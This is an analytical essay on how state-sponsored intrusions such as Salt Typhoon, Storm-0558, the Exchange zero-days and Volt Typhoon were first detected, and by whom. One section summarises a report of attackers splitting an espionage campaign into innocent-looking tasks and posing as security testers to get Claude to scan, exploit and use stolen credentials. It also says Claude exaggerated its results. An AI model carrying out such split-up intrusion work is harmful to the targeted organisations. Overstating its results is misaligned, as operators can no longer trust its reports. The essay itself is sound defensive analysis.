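The Board calls the State Department the first entity to detect the intrusion, and one of the Board's members, the NSA's director of cybersecurity, was well placed to know of any earlier detection. An intelligence agency might still have known about the operation and kept quiet, since a public report could leave out a secret detection. But that agency would then have allowed Chinese hackers to read the email of officials preparing for talks with China. The case is therefore modest evidence against the idea that intelligence agencies know first.

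The customer warned the vendor, and the vendor warned most of the other victims, even within the US government. The State Department detected the intruders on 15 June and contacted Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June. Neither department could see the other's mail logs, so State could not tell from its own records that Commerce was a victim.

### Other victims that found their intruders

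Few cases of self-detection are this well documented. Companies often announce that they discovered an intrusion without saying what led them to it, so someone else may have told them.

F5, whose BIG-IP products manage and protect traffic to other organisations' applications, disclosed a breach on 15 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that the company discovered the attackers on 9 August, and that they had "long-term, persistent access" to some systems. They took part of BIG-IP's source code and details of flaws that F5 was still working on. CISA, in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025), confirmed that the attackers were affiliated with a state and ordered federal agencies to update their F5 products.

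What happened on 9 August is not public. SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) relays the company's statement that it detected the breach, hired outside experts and "subsequently" informed law enforcement and government partners. That order suggests the government did not alert F5, although a customer or another security company could have. F5 therefore probably detected the breach itself, but only after the attackers had taken material that could help them break into its customers' systems.

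Google was breached in 2009 as part of Operation Aurora, a campaign from China against more than two dozen companies. Google researchers have since linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group responsible. In January 2010 Google announced that a sophisticated attack on its corporate systems had led to the theft of intellectual property and access to particular Gmail accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it was the only company to confirm that it was a victim and publicly blame China. The Board does not say what first alerted Google, so the case is poor evidence of how victims notice intrusions. It does show that the public record may be incomplete, since the other companies may have missed the intruders or found them and said nothing, and outsiders cannot tell which.

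Google responded by rebuilding its identity system so that, as far as possible, every credential it issued had a unique identifier recorded in a database. This lets Google recognise a forged credential, because the database has no record of it. Microsoft had no equivalent check in 2023.

The State Department also had experience to draw on. In Redmond Channel Partner's *State Department Got Mail -- and Hackers* (2007), an official says the department detected an earlier break-in "immediately" and tried to block the hackers' communications. An agency's own account of its speed deserves some scepticism, but this one suggests that the department was watching its networks for intruders long before Storm-0558, which would make it an unusually practised victim.

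### Why most victims would struggle to do the same

FireEye's investigation began when an employee appeared to register a new phone, and the State Department's began when an application read some email. Most organisations would have let these events pass. In each case, somebody could compare the event with what was normal, by asking the employee or checking a list of applications, and had the time and authority to pursue the mismatch. The Justice Department's Trustee Program also noticed something abnormal in 2020, but it had to rely on SolarWinds for an explanation. A victim that knows what is normal can spot an intruder, but it needs skilled investigators, or a supplier willing to do the work, to establish what happened.

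Victims have much more trouble telling an intrusion from normal activity when the attacker uses valid credentials. Help Net Security's *Attackers call employees' personal phones to break into Microsoft 365 accounts* (2026) describes a campaign, not attributed to a state, that Microsoft's researchers have tracked since May 2026. Callers pretend to be from the IT department and persuade employees to sign in through a fake page. The attackers then request lists of users, groups and files from Microsoft 365, as ordinary business software routinely does. They keep their downloads below 1,000 files or emails an hour to blend in with normal use. The researchers found that a single request looks innocent, and that the attack becomes visible only when one account makes several kinds of request in sequence.

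These attackers also register their own phone number or authenticator app on the account, the kind of event that exposed the intruders at FireEye. Victims can detect this by asking employees about new registrations. In several of the cases, though, investigators' only lead was an employee's memory of a call or text to a personal phone, which the employer did not monitor.

State hackers can also work inside a session that the user has already opened. The Hacker News' *Russian Espionage Group Exploited Zimbra Zero-Day to Steal Mail and 2FA Codes* (2026) describes how a Russian group sent malicious messages to users of Zimbra, an email system. When a recipient viewed the message, hidden code ran in their browser with their full access to the mailbox. It copied the last 90 days of mail, a saved password and the recovery codes for two-factor authentication. Because the recipient had logged in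 themselves, there was no false login to find. The group used the flaw for at least five months before Zimbra fixed it in November 2025.

Even this technique could leave a trace, because the code could create an extra password, named ZimbraWeb, that allowed access to mail without two-factor authentication. An administrator who routinely reviewed such passwords might have wondered who had created it. US and allied agencies and two security companies jointly published details of the campaign in July 2026, but the joint publication does not show who noticed it first. Some victims may have seen a trace without understanding it.

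The State Department's method depends above all on a record that the intruder cannot avoid creating and cannot delete. Exchange Online created the MailItemsAccessed entries on Microsoft's systems, where someone who could only read a mailbox could not delete them. Even an excellent security team has nothing to compare with normal activity when an edge device logs little or the intruder can delete a server's logs. A victim in that position has to detect the intruder elsewhere in its network or wait for an outsider to notice.

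## When governments detect the intrusion

The outsider that notices an intrusion may be a government agency, which can learn of it in three ways. It can monitor its own network, as the State Department did in 2023. It can use a court's authority to search the servers that hackers rent for attacks. Or it can break into the hackers' own network and watch them work, a kind of signals intelligence. A company can also monitor its own network, but it has no right to search someone else's server or break into a foreign spy agency.

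### How Salt Typhoon came to light

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. Fortune (2024) reported that the White House confirmed in December 2024 that the group had breached nine telecom companies. CyberScoop's *‘Whatever we did was not enough’* later put the total at around 80 firms. The hackers took records of who had called and texted whom for many customers. They also obtained the calls and messages of a much smaller number of people, many of whom worked in government or politics, according to Klepper's *FBI tells telecom firms to boost network security* (2024). China's embassy in Washington called the US allegations disinformation.

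In January 2025, days before she left office as CISA's director, Jen Easterly said the agency had seen the group on federal networks "before we understood it was Salt Typhoon" (Nextgov/FCW, *Salt Typhoon breach was first detected on federal networks, CISA head says*). She said her staff had treated it as a separate campaign and given it another name. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they connected activity at two civilian federal bodies, and that Easterly would not say when or how they had spotted it.

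These sightings helped investigators reach virtual private servers that the hackers were renting. Such a server is a share of a computer in a data centre, and almost anyone can lease one. Hackers route attacks through them so that the attacks seem to come from an ordinary address. In CISA's *Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats*, posted on the day of her talk, Easterly wrote that law enforcement had gained access to copies of the servers' contents. The copies showed how far the campaign extended, and the government could then warn companies it knew or suspected were victims.

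CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks* describes court orders and the seizure of servers, but Easterly's post mentions only images, or copies, of servers. The difference could have affected the investigation, since hackers would notice the loss of a server but might not notice that someone had copied it.

According to Easterly, the government detected the intrusion by monitoring federal networks, and searched the rented servers mainly to determine its scope. Investigators need a lead before they can ask a court for access to a particular server, but its contents may then let them identify victims who have noticed nothing.

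In her post, Easterly credited "industry tippers" as well as CISA's own sightings, but she did not name the companies or say what they reported. A CISA official who spoke anonymously to CyberScoop later in 2025 went further, saying that "none of these victims detected this activity" and questioning whether anyone would have found the campaign without the agency's information. Both had reason to credit CISA, since Easterly was presenting the episode as a result of improvements she had made and the official was responding to criticism of the agency.

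According to GeekWire, The New York Times reported in late 2024 that the telecom companies might still have been unaware of the intrusion if Microsoft's researchers had not spotted unusual activity earlier that year. The discovery set off a secret investigation in the summer. TipRanks' summary of the same report adds that Microsoft alerted the government, Verizon and AT&T. Senior officials said their investigation began slightly earlier, in late spring, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024).

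Both accounts may be true. CISA could have seen an intruder on federal networks without knowing what else the intruder was doing, and Microsoft could have been one of the companies whose tips led investigators to the telecom breaches. In that case, CISA had the earliest known signal, as the Justice Department did in the SolarWinds campaign, and Microsoft deserves at least part of the credit for recognizing the intrusion. But this is a reconstruction, since Easterly gave no date for CISA's first sighting and neither summary of the newspaper's report explains what Microsoft saw.

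T-Mobile claims to have caught the hackers itself. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, told Bloomberg News that engineers had noticed unauthorised users running commands on the company's network devices, apparently to work out how the network was built. He said in the interview, carried by Insurance Journal (2024), that the behaviour was not "inherently malicious" but was unusual enough to attract attention. The attempts came from another provider's network connected to T-Mobile's, and T-Mobile cut the link, according to The Record's *T-Mobile rebuffed breach attempts by hackers likely connected to China’s Salt Typhoon*.

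T-Mobile's case barely weakens CISA's claim that no victim detected the campaign. Its engineers spotted the commands in autumn 2024, after the press had exposed Salt Typhoon, and Simon said some of them were already known to be related to the group. T-Mobile also maintains that the intruders accessed no customer data, and it could not be certain who they were. Its experience still suggests that a telecom company can catch such an intruder when its engineers have some idea what to look for.

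The companies' own complaints better support CISA's claim. CyberScoop found that some of the largest telecom companies first heard of Salt Typhoon from a Wall Street Journal article in September 2024. A former official called it "stunning" that more and more affected companies turned out not to have known about the hacking. The hackers did not need extraordinary skill to stay hidden from them. A senior CISA official told reporters that none of the methods seemed new or highly sophisticated. In December 2024, CISA and the FBI issued guidance recommending basics such as keeping logs and listing every device on a network. British officials told Anne Neuberger, then deputy US national security adviser for cyber, that they would have found the hackers faster under Britain's telecom rules. CISA may therefore have detected the hackers before the companies did partly because the companies were doing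 little to look for them.

CISA's early sighting did not prevent the telecom breaches. The campaign had probably been running for one to two years before anyone uncovered it. Jamil Jaffer, a former member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, told CyberScoop that the government had held the information and "didn't know what to do with it". This criticism is harsh if CISA had seen only an unfamiliar intruder at two federal bodies, with nothing to connect it to telephone companies, but fair if the agency had clearer clues.

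The Board was supposed to investigate, and Jaffer would have pressed it to establish what the government had known and when. But the Trump administration removed all of the Board's members before the inquiry had made much progress. The Board never compared the parties' accounts as it had for Storm-0558, so CISA's version still relies largely on CISA's own statements.

### Watching hackers inside their own network

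A rented server can reveal an attack's targets but may not identify the people carrying it out. A Dutch intelligence service reportedly saw both when it watched Cozy Bear, a group that works for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Russian service is also accused of the SolarWinds campaign.

The main account is *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, which de Volkskrant published in January 2018 after a joint investigation with the television programme Nieuwsuur. It reports that in summer 2014, hackers from the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, got into the computer network of a university building near Red Square in Moscow. They could follow everything the hacking group Cozy Bear did. They also took over the security camera that recorded who entered the group's room, and worked out which agency was in charge by comparing the pictures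 with those of known Russian spies.

That November, the AIVD saw the group prepare an attack on the US State Department. The Russians already had several officials' login details and used them to enter the unclassified part of its network. The Dutch services told the NSA's liaison officer in The Hague, who alerted other US agencies.

The hackers' malware inside the department received instructions from servers outside it and sent information back to them. The Dutch told the Americans where those servers were. According to de Volkskrant, NSA and FBI teams repeatedly cut off access to them over 24 hours as the Russians tried to reconnect. A victim relying on its own logs would have had to pick out each of these connections from all its other traffic.

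The Russians still used the State Department's network to send a deceptive email to someone at the White House, who entered his login details on a fake page and gave the hackers access to White House email. In 2015 the AIVD watched from the hackers' side as Cozy Bear broke into the Democratic Party's systems and copied thousands of emails and documents. It alerted the Americans again, but they took months to understand the warning, and the hackers kept the documents.

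De Volkskrant's account depends heavily on six unnamed American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to respond, and the Dutch interior minister would not address the report, according to AP. Bershidsky (2018) noted in The Moscow Times that almost all other substantial reports about Russian interference in the US election also relied on anonymous sources. A named official's remarks support part of the story. Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director, told a public forum in March 2017 that the agency could see how the attackers were changing their methods. This is consistent with someone watching from the attackers' side, but he did not mention the Dutch in the remarks that de Volkskrant quotes. The details about the building, the camera and the AIVD's role all depend on the unnamed sources.

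US intelligence may have had similar visibility into Chinese military hackers in 2020. That autumn the NSA discovered that the hackers had penetrated Japan's classified defence networks, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by Stars and Stripes (2023). General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, flew to Tokyo with White House official Matthew Pottinger. They warned the defence minister, who was concerned enough to arrange for them to tell the prime minister in person.

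The Post spoke to about a dozen current and former US and Japanese officials, again on condition of anonymity. The Japan Times (2023) reported that when the story appeared, Japan's defence minister said Tokyo had not confirmed any leak of top secret information, which was not a denial that hackers had got in.

Schneier (2023) notes in *China Hacked Japan's Military Networks* that it is not public how the NSA learned of the intrusion. The agency could have been inside the Chinese hackers' network or the Japanese ministry's, or had an informant. The case is reasonable evidence that an intelligence agency can know of an intrusion before the victim does, but much weaker evidence that the NSA discovered this one by spying on the hackers.

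### Why agencies see only part of the picture

The NSA discovered Chinese hackers in an ally's defence networks while the SolarWinds hackers were inside US federal agencies, apparently without the NSA's knowledge. Both intrusions involved leading spy services and government targets.

Intelligence agencies choose whom to watch, and access to one group of hackers does not reveal what another is doing. Even good access can be accidental and brief. De Volkskrant describes the Dutch agency AIVD's access to Cozy Bear's network as something of a "fluke" and estimates that it lasted between one year and two and a half. Hacker groups often change their methods, and even a different firewall can shut out whoever is watching. The AIVD had lost this access by January 2018, a year before the earliest confirmed entry into SolarWinds.

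Agencies' attention is also limited. On 25 March 2021, the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Nakasone about why his organisations had missed SolarWinds. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand reminded him that a year earlier he had talked of understanding America's adversaries better than they understood themselves. He replied that he had been referring to election interference. To protect the 2020 election, Cyber Command had sent teams on 11 missions in nine countries to search partners' networks for foreign hackers. This work may have left fewer people to look for an operation like SolarWinds, although Nakasone did not say so.

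He blamed a legal limit instead, saying the problem was that "we can't see all of the dots", not a failure to connect them. The NSA and Cyber Command operate outside the United States. Foreign hackers know this, so they rent servers from American internet companies and attack from those. The FBI can legally conduct surveillance inside the country, but hackers can set up a server, use it and take it down before a court issues a warrant.

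Neuberger had given much the same explanation in February 2021. The SolarWinds hackers had launched their attack from inside the United States, and the intelligence community "largely has no visibility into private sector networks", she said, quoted in CRN's *SolarWinds Hacked From Inside U.S., 100+ Orgs Compromised*. She attributed this to the country's choice to have both privacy and security.

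In Nextgov's *Director Says NSA’s Domestic Surveillance Authority ‘Rightly’ Limited* (2021), Nakasone suggested partnerships with companies, or laws requiring them to know who their customers are, but did not ask Congress to lift the restriction. He told the committee that the issue went to the heart of the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. He also complained of legal barriers and disincentives to companies sharing information with the government.

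The legal limit is real but does not explain the whole failure. The hackers worked for a Russian agency, and the law Nakasone described did not stop the NSA from spying on that agency in Russia. The victims also included federal agencies, whose networks the government could have monitored without any foreign-intelligence powers. According to PBS, Neuberger said the administration supported changing the "culture and authorities" that had prevented detection on federal civilian systems. Officials explaining a failure also have some reason to emphasise a restriction that most people would defend.

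In the Salt Typhoon case, investigators obtained images of the hackers' rented servers, so legal process is sometimes fast enough to be useful. But they already had leads from federal networks and private companies, and the campaign had been under way for a long time.

An agency can also search a private network if the owner lets it in. CISA reports that its threat hunters, who look for intruders that automatic alerts have missed, have found Chinese hackers in the networks of energy, transport, water and telecom organisations. CISA believes what it has found is probably "just the tip of the iceberg". Such searches give the government a better view, but only of the organisations that agree to them.

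### The cost of acting on a discovery

An agency that learns of an intrusion by spying on the hackers has to decide whether to use what it knows. If it tells a victim exactly which accounts the hackers control, and the victim closes them all at once, the hackers may conclude that someone is watching and change their systems, which would cut off the agency's access. The warning would then have protected that victim, but the agency could no longer see the hackers' other victims.

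Some hackers seem to check whether anyone has detected them. According to one of de Volkskrant's American sources, the NSA got into the phones of several senior Russian intelligence officers in late 2015 and learned that the Russians searched the internet for news of an attack just before it began.

An agency can try to protect its source by giving a warning without explaining how it knows. The Americans did this with Japan, with discouraging results. The Chinese hackers were still in Japan's defence networks in early 2021, months after Nakasone's visit, and that autumn Washington obtained new information showing that Japan had made little progress in shutting them out. Neuberger flew to Tokyo in November 2021 but could not reveal how US agencies knew about the breach. She tried to reassure her hosts indirectly that the Americans were not in their networks. They had reason to doubt this,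 because WikiLeaks had revealed in 2015 that the NSA had spied on 35 targets in Japan.

Japan had also been reluctant to let a Cyber Command team search its defence networks. The two governments eventually agreed that Japanese companies would look for weaknesses and American specialists would review the results. The secrecy must have made the warning easier to put off, because Japan had to judge a very serious claim without seeing the evidence behind it. The delay had other causes too. The United States was changing presidents when Nakasone gave his warning, and the new administration spent much of 2021 dealing with other breaches.

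Sharing a discovery can expose the source even when the recipient acts on it. After the Dutch helped the United States, American intelligence services told the press about the access a "western ally" had. De Volkskrant reports that this angered the Dutch services and that they became much more cautious about sharing intelligence. An agency exposed in this way may wait longer before warning an ally again, or tell it less.

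### Whether seeing the thief's side puts governments first

The best reason to expect governments to detect intrusions first is that only they can lawfully watch hackers as they work. An agency already watching the hackers' screens can see them despite the precautions that hide them from a victim. Even if a theft leaves no trace on the victim's network, an agency inside the hackers' network could see the stolen files arrive. If de Volkskrant's sources are right, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD saw something close to this when Cozy Bear copied the Democratic Party's emails.

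But an agency has to be in the right network at the right time, and outsiders can't check how often that happens. The Dutch and Japanese cases became public because officials spoke to reporters, in the Dutch case partly to prove that Russia had interfered in an election. Agencies may have had many other successes that nobody had a reason to leak. They may also go for years without seeing the groups that do the most damage. The two cases show that this kind of detection is possible, but not how common it is.

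Failures are a little easier to see, because someone else may find the intrusion, as FireEye and the State Department did. Even if an intelligence agency secretly knew of SolarWinds or Storm-0558, no agency warned the hacked organisations in time.

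## When security and technology companies detect the intrusion

FireEye warned of the SolarWinds intrusion, and Microsoft warned of the one by Storm-0558. When a security or technology company finds signs of an intrusion at one organisation, it can look for the same signs at thousands of others.

### From one odd event to a list of victims

The attacks of July 2025 on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, show how such a search works. The Dutch firm Eye Security (2025) noticed unusual activity on a customer's SharePoint server on the evening of 18 July. An intruder had uploaded a malicious file that let them copy the server's cryptographic keys. The keys would let the intruder get back in even after the owner had installed Microsoft's fixes.

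The firm's analysts then investigated how the file had got there and concluded that the attackers were using a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a working fix. The customer's problem therefore mattered to everyone who ran the same software, and the analysts now knew what to look for.

Many SharePoint servers are connected to the internet, so an outsider can check them for some signs of compromise without logging in. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) reports that the firm scanned more than 23,000 servers worldwide and found over 400 compromised systems. Most of the victims had probably never dealt with Eye Security. DIVD (2025), a group of Dutch volunteers, began its own search on 19 July and started working with Eye Security the next day. When DIVD confirms a likely compromise, it notifies the organisation directly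 or through a trusted intermediary. *SharePoint Exploits Impact 100 Entities* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the early victims were mostly in the United States and Germany, and that Google tied some of the attacks to Chinese hackers.

Eye Security says it was the first to identify large-scale exploitation of the flaw, but other companies had earlier traces of it. Sophos (2025) reports that its software blocked an intruder's commands on a Middle Eastern customer's server on the morning of 17 July. Rapid7 (2025) dates the first attempts in several companies' telemetry to 7 July. It is unclear whether anyone noticed those attempts at the time, because companies can find an attack in old logs once they know what it looks like. Eye Security therefore has a good claim to have recognised the campaign first, but a weaker one to have picked up the first sign of it.

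The attacks may have begun even before 7 July. Techzine questions whether Eye Security caught them in time, since researchers had used the flaw to break into SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May.

### The Exchange campaign of 2021

Eye Security published its findings the day after its alert. When hackers attacked Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021, security companies knew about the attacks more than a month before the public did.

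Volexity, which had earlier pursued the SolarWinds hackers through a think tank's network, was monitoring its customers' network traffic. *Operation Exchange Marauder* (Grunzweig, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021) describes how the firm noticed two customers' Exchange servers sending large amounts of data to addresses that did not seem to belong to legitimate users. The servers' logs also showed someone sending data to image and font files on Exchange's web page, though browsers normally only download such files.

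Volexity first suspected a backdoor but found none when it copied and examined the servers' memory. The attackers were using a previously unknown flaw in Exchange to copy whole mailboxes without a password, and needed to know only which server and account they wanted. A customer who searched for malware at this stage could have found nothing and concluded that it had not been breached.

The chronology below draws on Volexity's post, a journalist's site, KrebsOnSecurity (2021), and Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42 (2021).

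| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Earliest known attack, which Volexity added to its account in March |
| 5 January | DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security firm, reports two flaws in Exchange to Microsoft |
| 18 January | Dubex, a Danish security firm, first sees attacks on its clients |
| 27 January | Dubex reports the attacks to Microsoft |
| 2 February | Volexity reports the attacks to Microsoft |
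| 18 February | Microsoft tells DEVCORE that it plans to release a fix on 9 March |
| 26–27 February | Attackers begin breaking into Exchange servers indiscriminately |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the fix a week early, and it and Volexity publish their findings |

KrebsOnSecurity says that Volexity spotted the attacks on 6 January. Volexity's post says only that it noticed the traffic in January, and originally gave 6 January as the date of the earliest attack, which is easily confused with the date of detection. The exact day Volexity noticed the traffic remains unclear.

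DEVCORE had found the flaws by studying Exchange, without seeing an attack. Microsoft says it first learned of the problem from DEVCORE's report, according to Risky Business' *Web shells everywhere*. The earliest known reports of attacks came from Dubex and Volexity, and Microsoft thanks both firms in *HAFNIUM targeting Exchange Servers with 0-day exploits* (2021). Microsoft opens that post by saying it "has detected" the attacks, so a reader who stopped there would wrongly conclude that Microsoft noticed them first.

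Microsoft wrote Exchange, but about 400,000 Exchange servers ran on other organisations' premises, where Microsoft could see much less than in its own cloud. The flaws did not affect Exchange Online, the hosted service in which Microsoft later traced Storm-0558's victims.

Another company, the security firm Trend Micro, saw signs of the intrusion but misread them. On 29 January it described attackers planting web shells on Exchange servers. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder send commands to a web server. Trend Micro attributed the attacks to an older flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2020. If that were the only cause, customers who had installed the fix would have been safe from these attacks.

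Microsoft attributed the first attacks to HAFNIUM, a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors, but others were also attacking before the fix came out. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, identified three more groups, and Unit 42 found six different passwords on web shells from the last days of February. Rapid7's *Mass Exploitation of Exchange Server Zero-Day CVEs* (2021) reports a rise in attacks from 27 February, the day Microsoft told DEVCORE the fix was almost ready.

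ESET points out that these groups could not have found the flaws by studying a fix, as hackers often do, because none existed yet. Nicholas Weaver, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, thought the original attackers knew or guessed that their method would soon become worthless. Newspapers reported that Microsoft was investigating whether attack code it had received from DEVCORE had leaked. One of the passwords was "orange", possibly a reference to Orange Tsai, the DEVCORE researcher who found the flaws. The password may point to a leak, but a leak from Microsoft could explain only the later wave, since the first known attack came two days before DEVCORE's report.

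Most of the damage came at the end. On 5 March KrebsOnSecurity reported that attackers had put backdoors in at least 30,000 American organisations. ESET found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, and said its count was incomplete. On 8 March Unit 42 estimated that more than 125,000 servers still lacked the fix, which could not remove an intruder who was already inside. Volunteers at DIVD scanned over 250,000 Exchange servers and sent more than 46,000 emails to try to reach the owners, according to Threatpost (2021).

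Microsoft might have limited the harm by warning customers in February. On 2 March, Volexity advised temporarily cutting Exchange off from the outside, which required no fix and would have worked a month earlier. But other hacking groups would also have learned from a public warning where to look, and ESET saw many more of them attack the day after Microsoft announced the flaws. The argument for waiting was reasonable while the attacks were few and targeted, but it no longer held after 26 February, when the attackers stopped being selective. Microsoft announced the flaws four days later.

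Government first appears in this chronology on 4 March, when the White House's national security adviser urged people to install the fix. Agencies may have known more than they said. But HAFNIUM worked mainly from rented servers in the United States, where the law limits what the NSA can watch. The companies did not need to watch those servers because they were already looking at the victims' servers.

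### Volt Typhoon and the disputed first sighting

Companies and governments sometimes publish together, which makes it harder to tell who saw an intruder first. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and security agencies from five countries described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had entered the networks of American infrastructure companies, including telecom networks in Guam, a Pacific island with a large US air base. Microsoft judged that the group was probably preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, according to The Record's *Chinese state-backed hacking group compromised US critical infrastructure orgs*.

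The group used stolen passwords and Windows' built-in administrative tools, and routed its traffic through home routers and similar devices. The agencies published examples of the commands it ran, but warned that administrators also use many of them in ordinary work.

OODA Loop's *Microsoft, CISA, NSA, FBI, and the Five Eyes* (2023) reproduces much of the New York Times' reporting on the discovery. Tom Burt, who oversaw Microsoft's threat intelligence unit, told the newspaper that his analysts had found the code "while investigating intrusion activity impacting a U.S. port". Microsoft again searched outwards from one victim, tracing the intrusion back and finding other networks that the group had entered, including some in Guam.

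Other accounts divide the credit differently. According to OODA Loop, the Times reported that American intelligence agencies and Microsoft detected the code in about February 2023. A trade article, *'Volt Typhoon' China-Backed APT Infiltrates US Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, also draws on the Times but says that the NSA discovered the Guam intrusions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Volt Typhoon* (2023) credits both the agencies and Microsoft. The agencies' own advisory says that "private sector partners" found that the campaign affected networks across critical infrastructure. Kristina Walter, an NSA official, later said that the agency had found the hackers "with private sector, with FBI", according to TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*.

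Burt's account is the most useful of these because it explains how the discovery happened. It supports crediting Microsoft with much of the scoping, as does the advisory, whose authors had no obvious reason to give credit away. It doesn't settle who had the first signal. Burt did not say what had led Microsoft to the port, and it could have been the port's own staff, another company or a government tip. The NSA may also have seen something abroad that it has never described. Morgan Adamski, who ran the NSA's centre for working with companies, described the usual position: "We see something in SIGINT, our partners see activity on their networks." (SIGINT is signals intelligence.)

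The joint publication was a fairly new practice. According to OODA Loop, the US government had usually withheld such findings or shared them with only a few companies. By publishing this time, it gave up any chance of watching the group unnoticed, but let thousands of organisations search their own logs for signs of the group.

### When the attackers use a company's AI model

AI developers can now detect intrusions too, because hackers use their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude, its AI model, but it says it recognized this as espionage only after further investigation.

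By Anthropic's account, the hackers built a system that split an attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The hackers also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of this work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The volume and persistence of the activity eventually exposed the group.

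The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it traced the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Volexity and Eye Security had to start from the traces an attacker left on a victim's systems. Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions and see what came back from many targets at once, which is closer to the position of the Dutch intelligence service when it was inside Cozy Bear's network. Unlike the Dutch service, Anthropic did not need to break in, because the attackers were sending their work to its own computers. This also made it much easier to determine the extent of the campaign, at least for the part that ran through Claude.

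Outsiders can check very little of this. Volexity's post on Exchange listed addresses the attackers had used, files they had targeted and rules for finding their web shells. Anthropic's report has no such list, so an organisation that feared it was among the 30 targets could not use the report to search its logs. The report also names no victims and gives no reason for attributing the group to China. According to the report, Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so its own statements are poor evidence that an intrusion succeeded. Anthropic does not say how it confirmed the handful of intrusions that did succeed.

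Anthropic can partly defend leaving out details. Naming victims could harm them, and the company says it privately gave information to the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. The attackers mostly used common open-source tools, so a list of their software would have been less helpful than usual, but the internet addresses they connected from might still have helped others. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how readers understood the case, and its report argues that Claude's abilities make it "crucial for cyber defense".

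The basic claim that hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations is credible, because Anthropic held the records and the episode was embarrassing for the company. The attribution to China and the estimate of how much Claude did by itself depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic does not say whether any victims had already noticed the intruders, so its report cannot show that it detected them first.

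An AI developer also loses sight of attackers who switch to a competitor's model or run a downloadable one on their own computers. GTG-1002 seems to have passed its access to other teams after breaking in, and Anthropic could see what those teams did only if they also used Claude. Even so, the company now reports on many more groups. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists 37 GTG labels for Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, though the list does not show how many of the labelled groups work for a state.

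### What companies miss or keep to themselves

Volexity noticed the Exchange attacks because two of the victims were paying it to monitor their networks. An organisation without such a contract had to wait for a public announcement or an email from a stranger. ESET could count web shells only on servers that sent it telemetry. No single company could see all the victims. When a reader asked where the figure of 30,000 came from, KrebsOnSecurity explained that internet providers and hosting companies each estimate how many of the machines they can see are compromised, and somebody adds up the results.

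Internet scans can reach organisations that aren't customers of any security company, but they detect only what an intruder leaves visible from outside. The first Exchange attackers copied email and at that stage left no web shell, so a scan for web shells in March would have missed any victim where they did nothing more. It would have found many of the web shells left by the careless attackers who came later. The organisations that interested the spies most could therefore have been the hardest to identify from outside, and would have had to search their own logs from January.

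Companies also sometimes miss intrusions into their own systems. SolarWinds distributed a backdoor planted by its attackers for months, and Microsoft, which has found intruders in many of its customers' networks, failed to notice that Storm-0558 had taken its signing key.

Security companies have a commercial reason to announce what they find, because being first to spot a major campaign is good advertising. Volexity ended its post on Exchange by inviting readers who feared a breach to get in touch. This motive doesn't make the findings unreliable. Volexity published enough detail for others to check its work, and DomainTools' *Examining Exchange Exploitation and its Lessons for Defenders* notes that FireEye independently reported overlapping attacks. But the motive does favour new and dramatic discoveries over repeat sightings of familiar groups, which affects any count of who detects what.

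Security companies sometimes withhold information to protect customers. Eye Security would not identify the SharePoint victims, and Volexity kept back the technical details of the Exchange attack so that others could not copy it. Companies have less defensible reasons to keep quiet when the flaw is in their own product. SolarWinds kept quiet when Palo Alto Networks asked whether it had seen similar attacks. Microsoft was more forthcoming with Dubex, and said on 8 February that it had escalated Dubex's report. But Dubex's chief technology officer said the firm never got a "real" confirmation of the flaw before the fix came out, although its clients were among the victims.

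## What the counts of detections show and hide

Victims, governments and vendors have each been the first to notice a major intrusion. Case histories can't establish how often each comes first, because the best-documented cases tend to be ones where a regulator sued, an official leaked or a vendor wanted publicity. A count of many intrusions should give a fairer picture, but the available counts don't quite measure who detected each intrusion first.

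### A year of investigations

The most useful figures come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Victims first found evidence of malicious activity themselves in 52% of the company's 2025 cases. An outside party, such as the police or a security company, told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%, typically in a ransom note. In 2024, the shares for victims and outside parties were both 43%.

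In *M-Trends 2026*, a post announcing the figures, Kutscher (2026) takes the rise from 43% to 52% as a sign that organisations are getting better at seeing into their own networks, but the longer series gives less reason for confidence.

| Year | Victim detected the breach itself | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6% | 416 days |
| 2012 | 37% | 243 days |
| 2017 | 62% | 101 days |
| 2020 | 59% | 24 days |
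| 2022 | 37% | 16 days |
| 2023 | 46% | 10 days |
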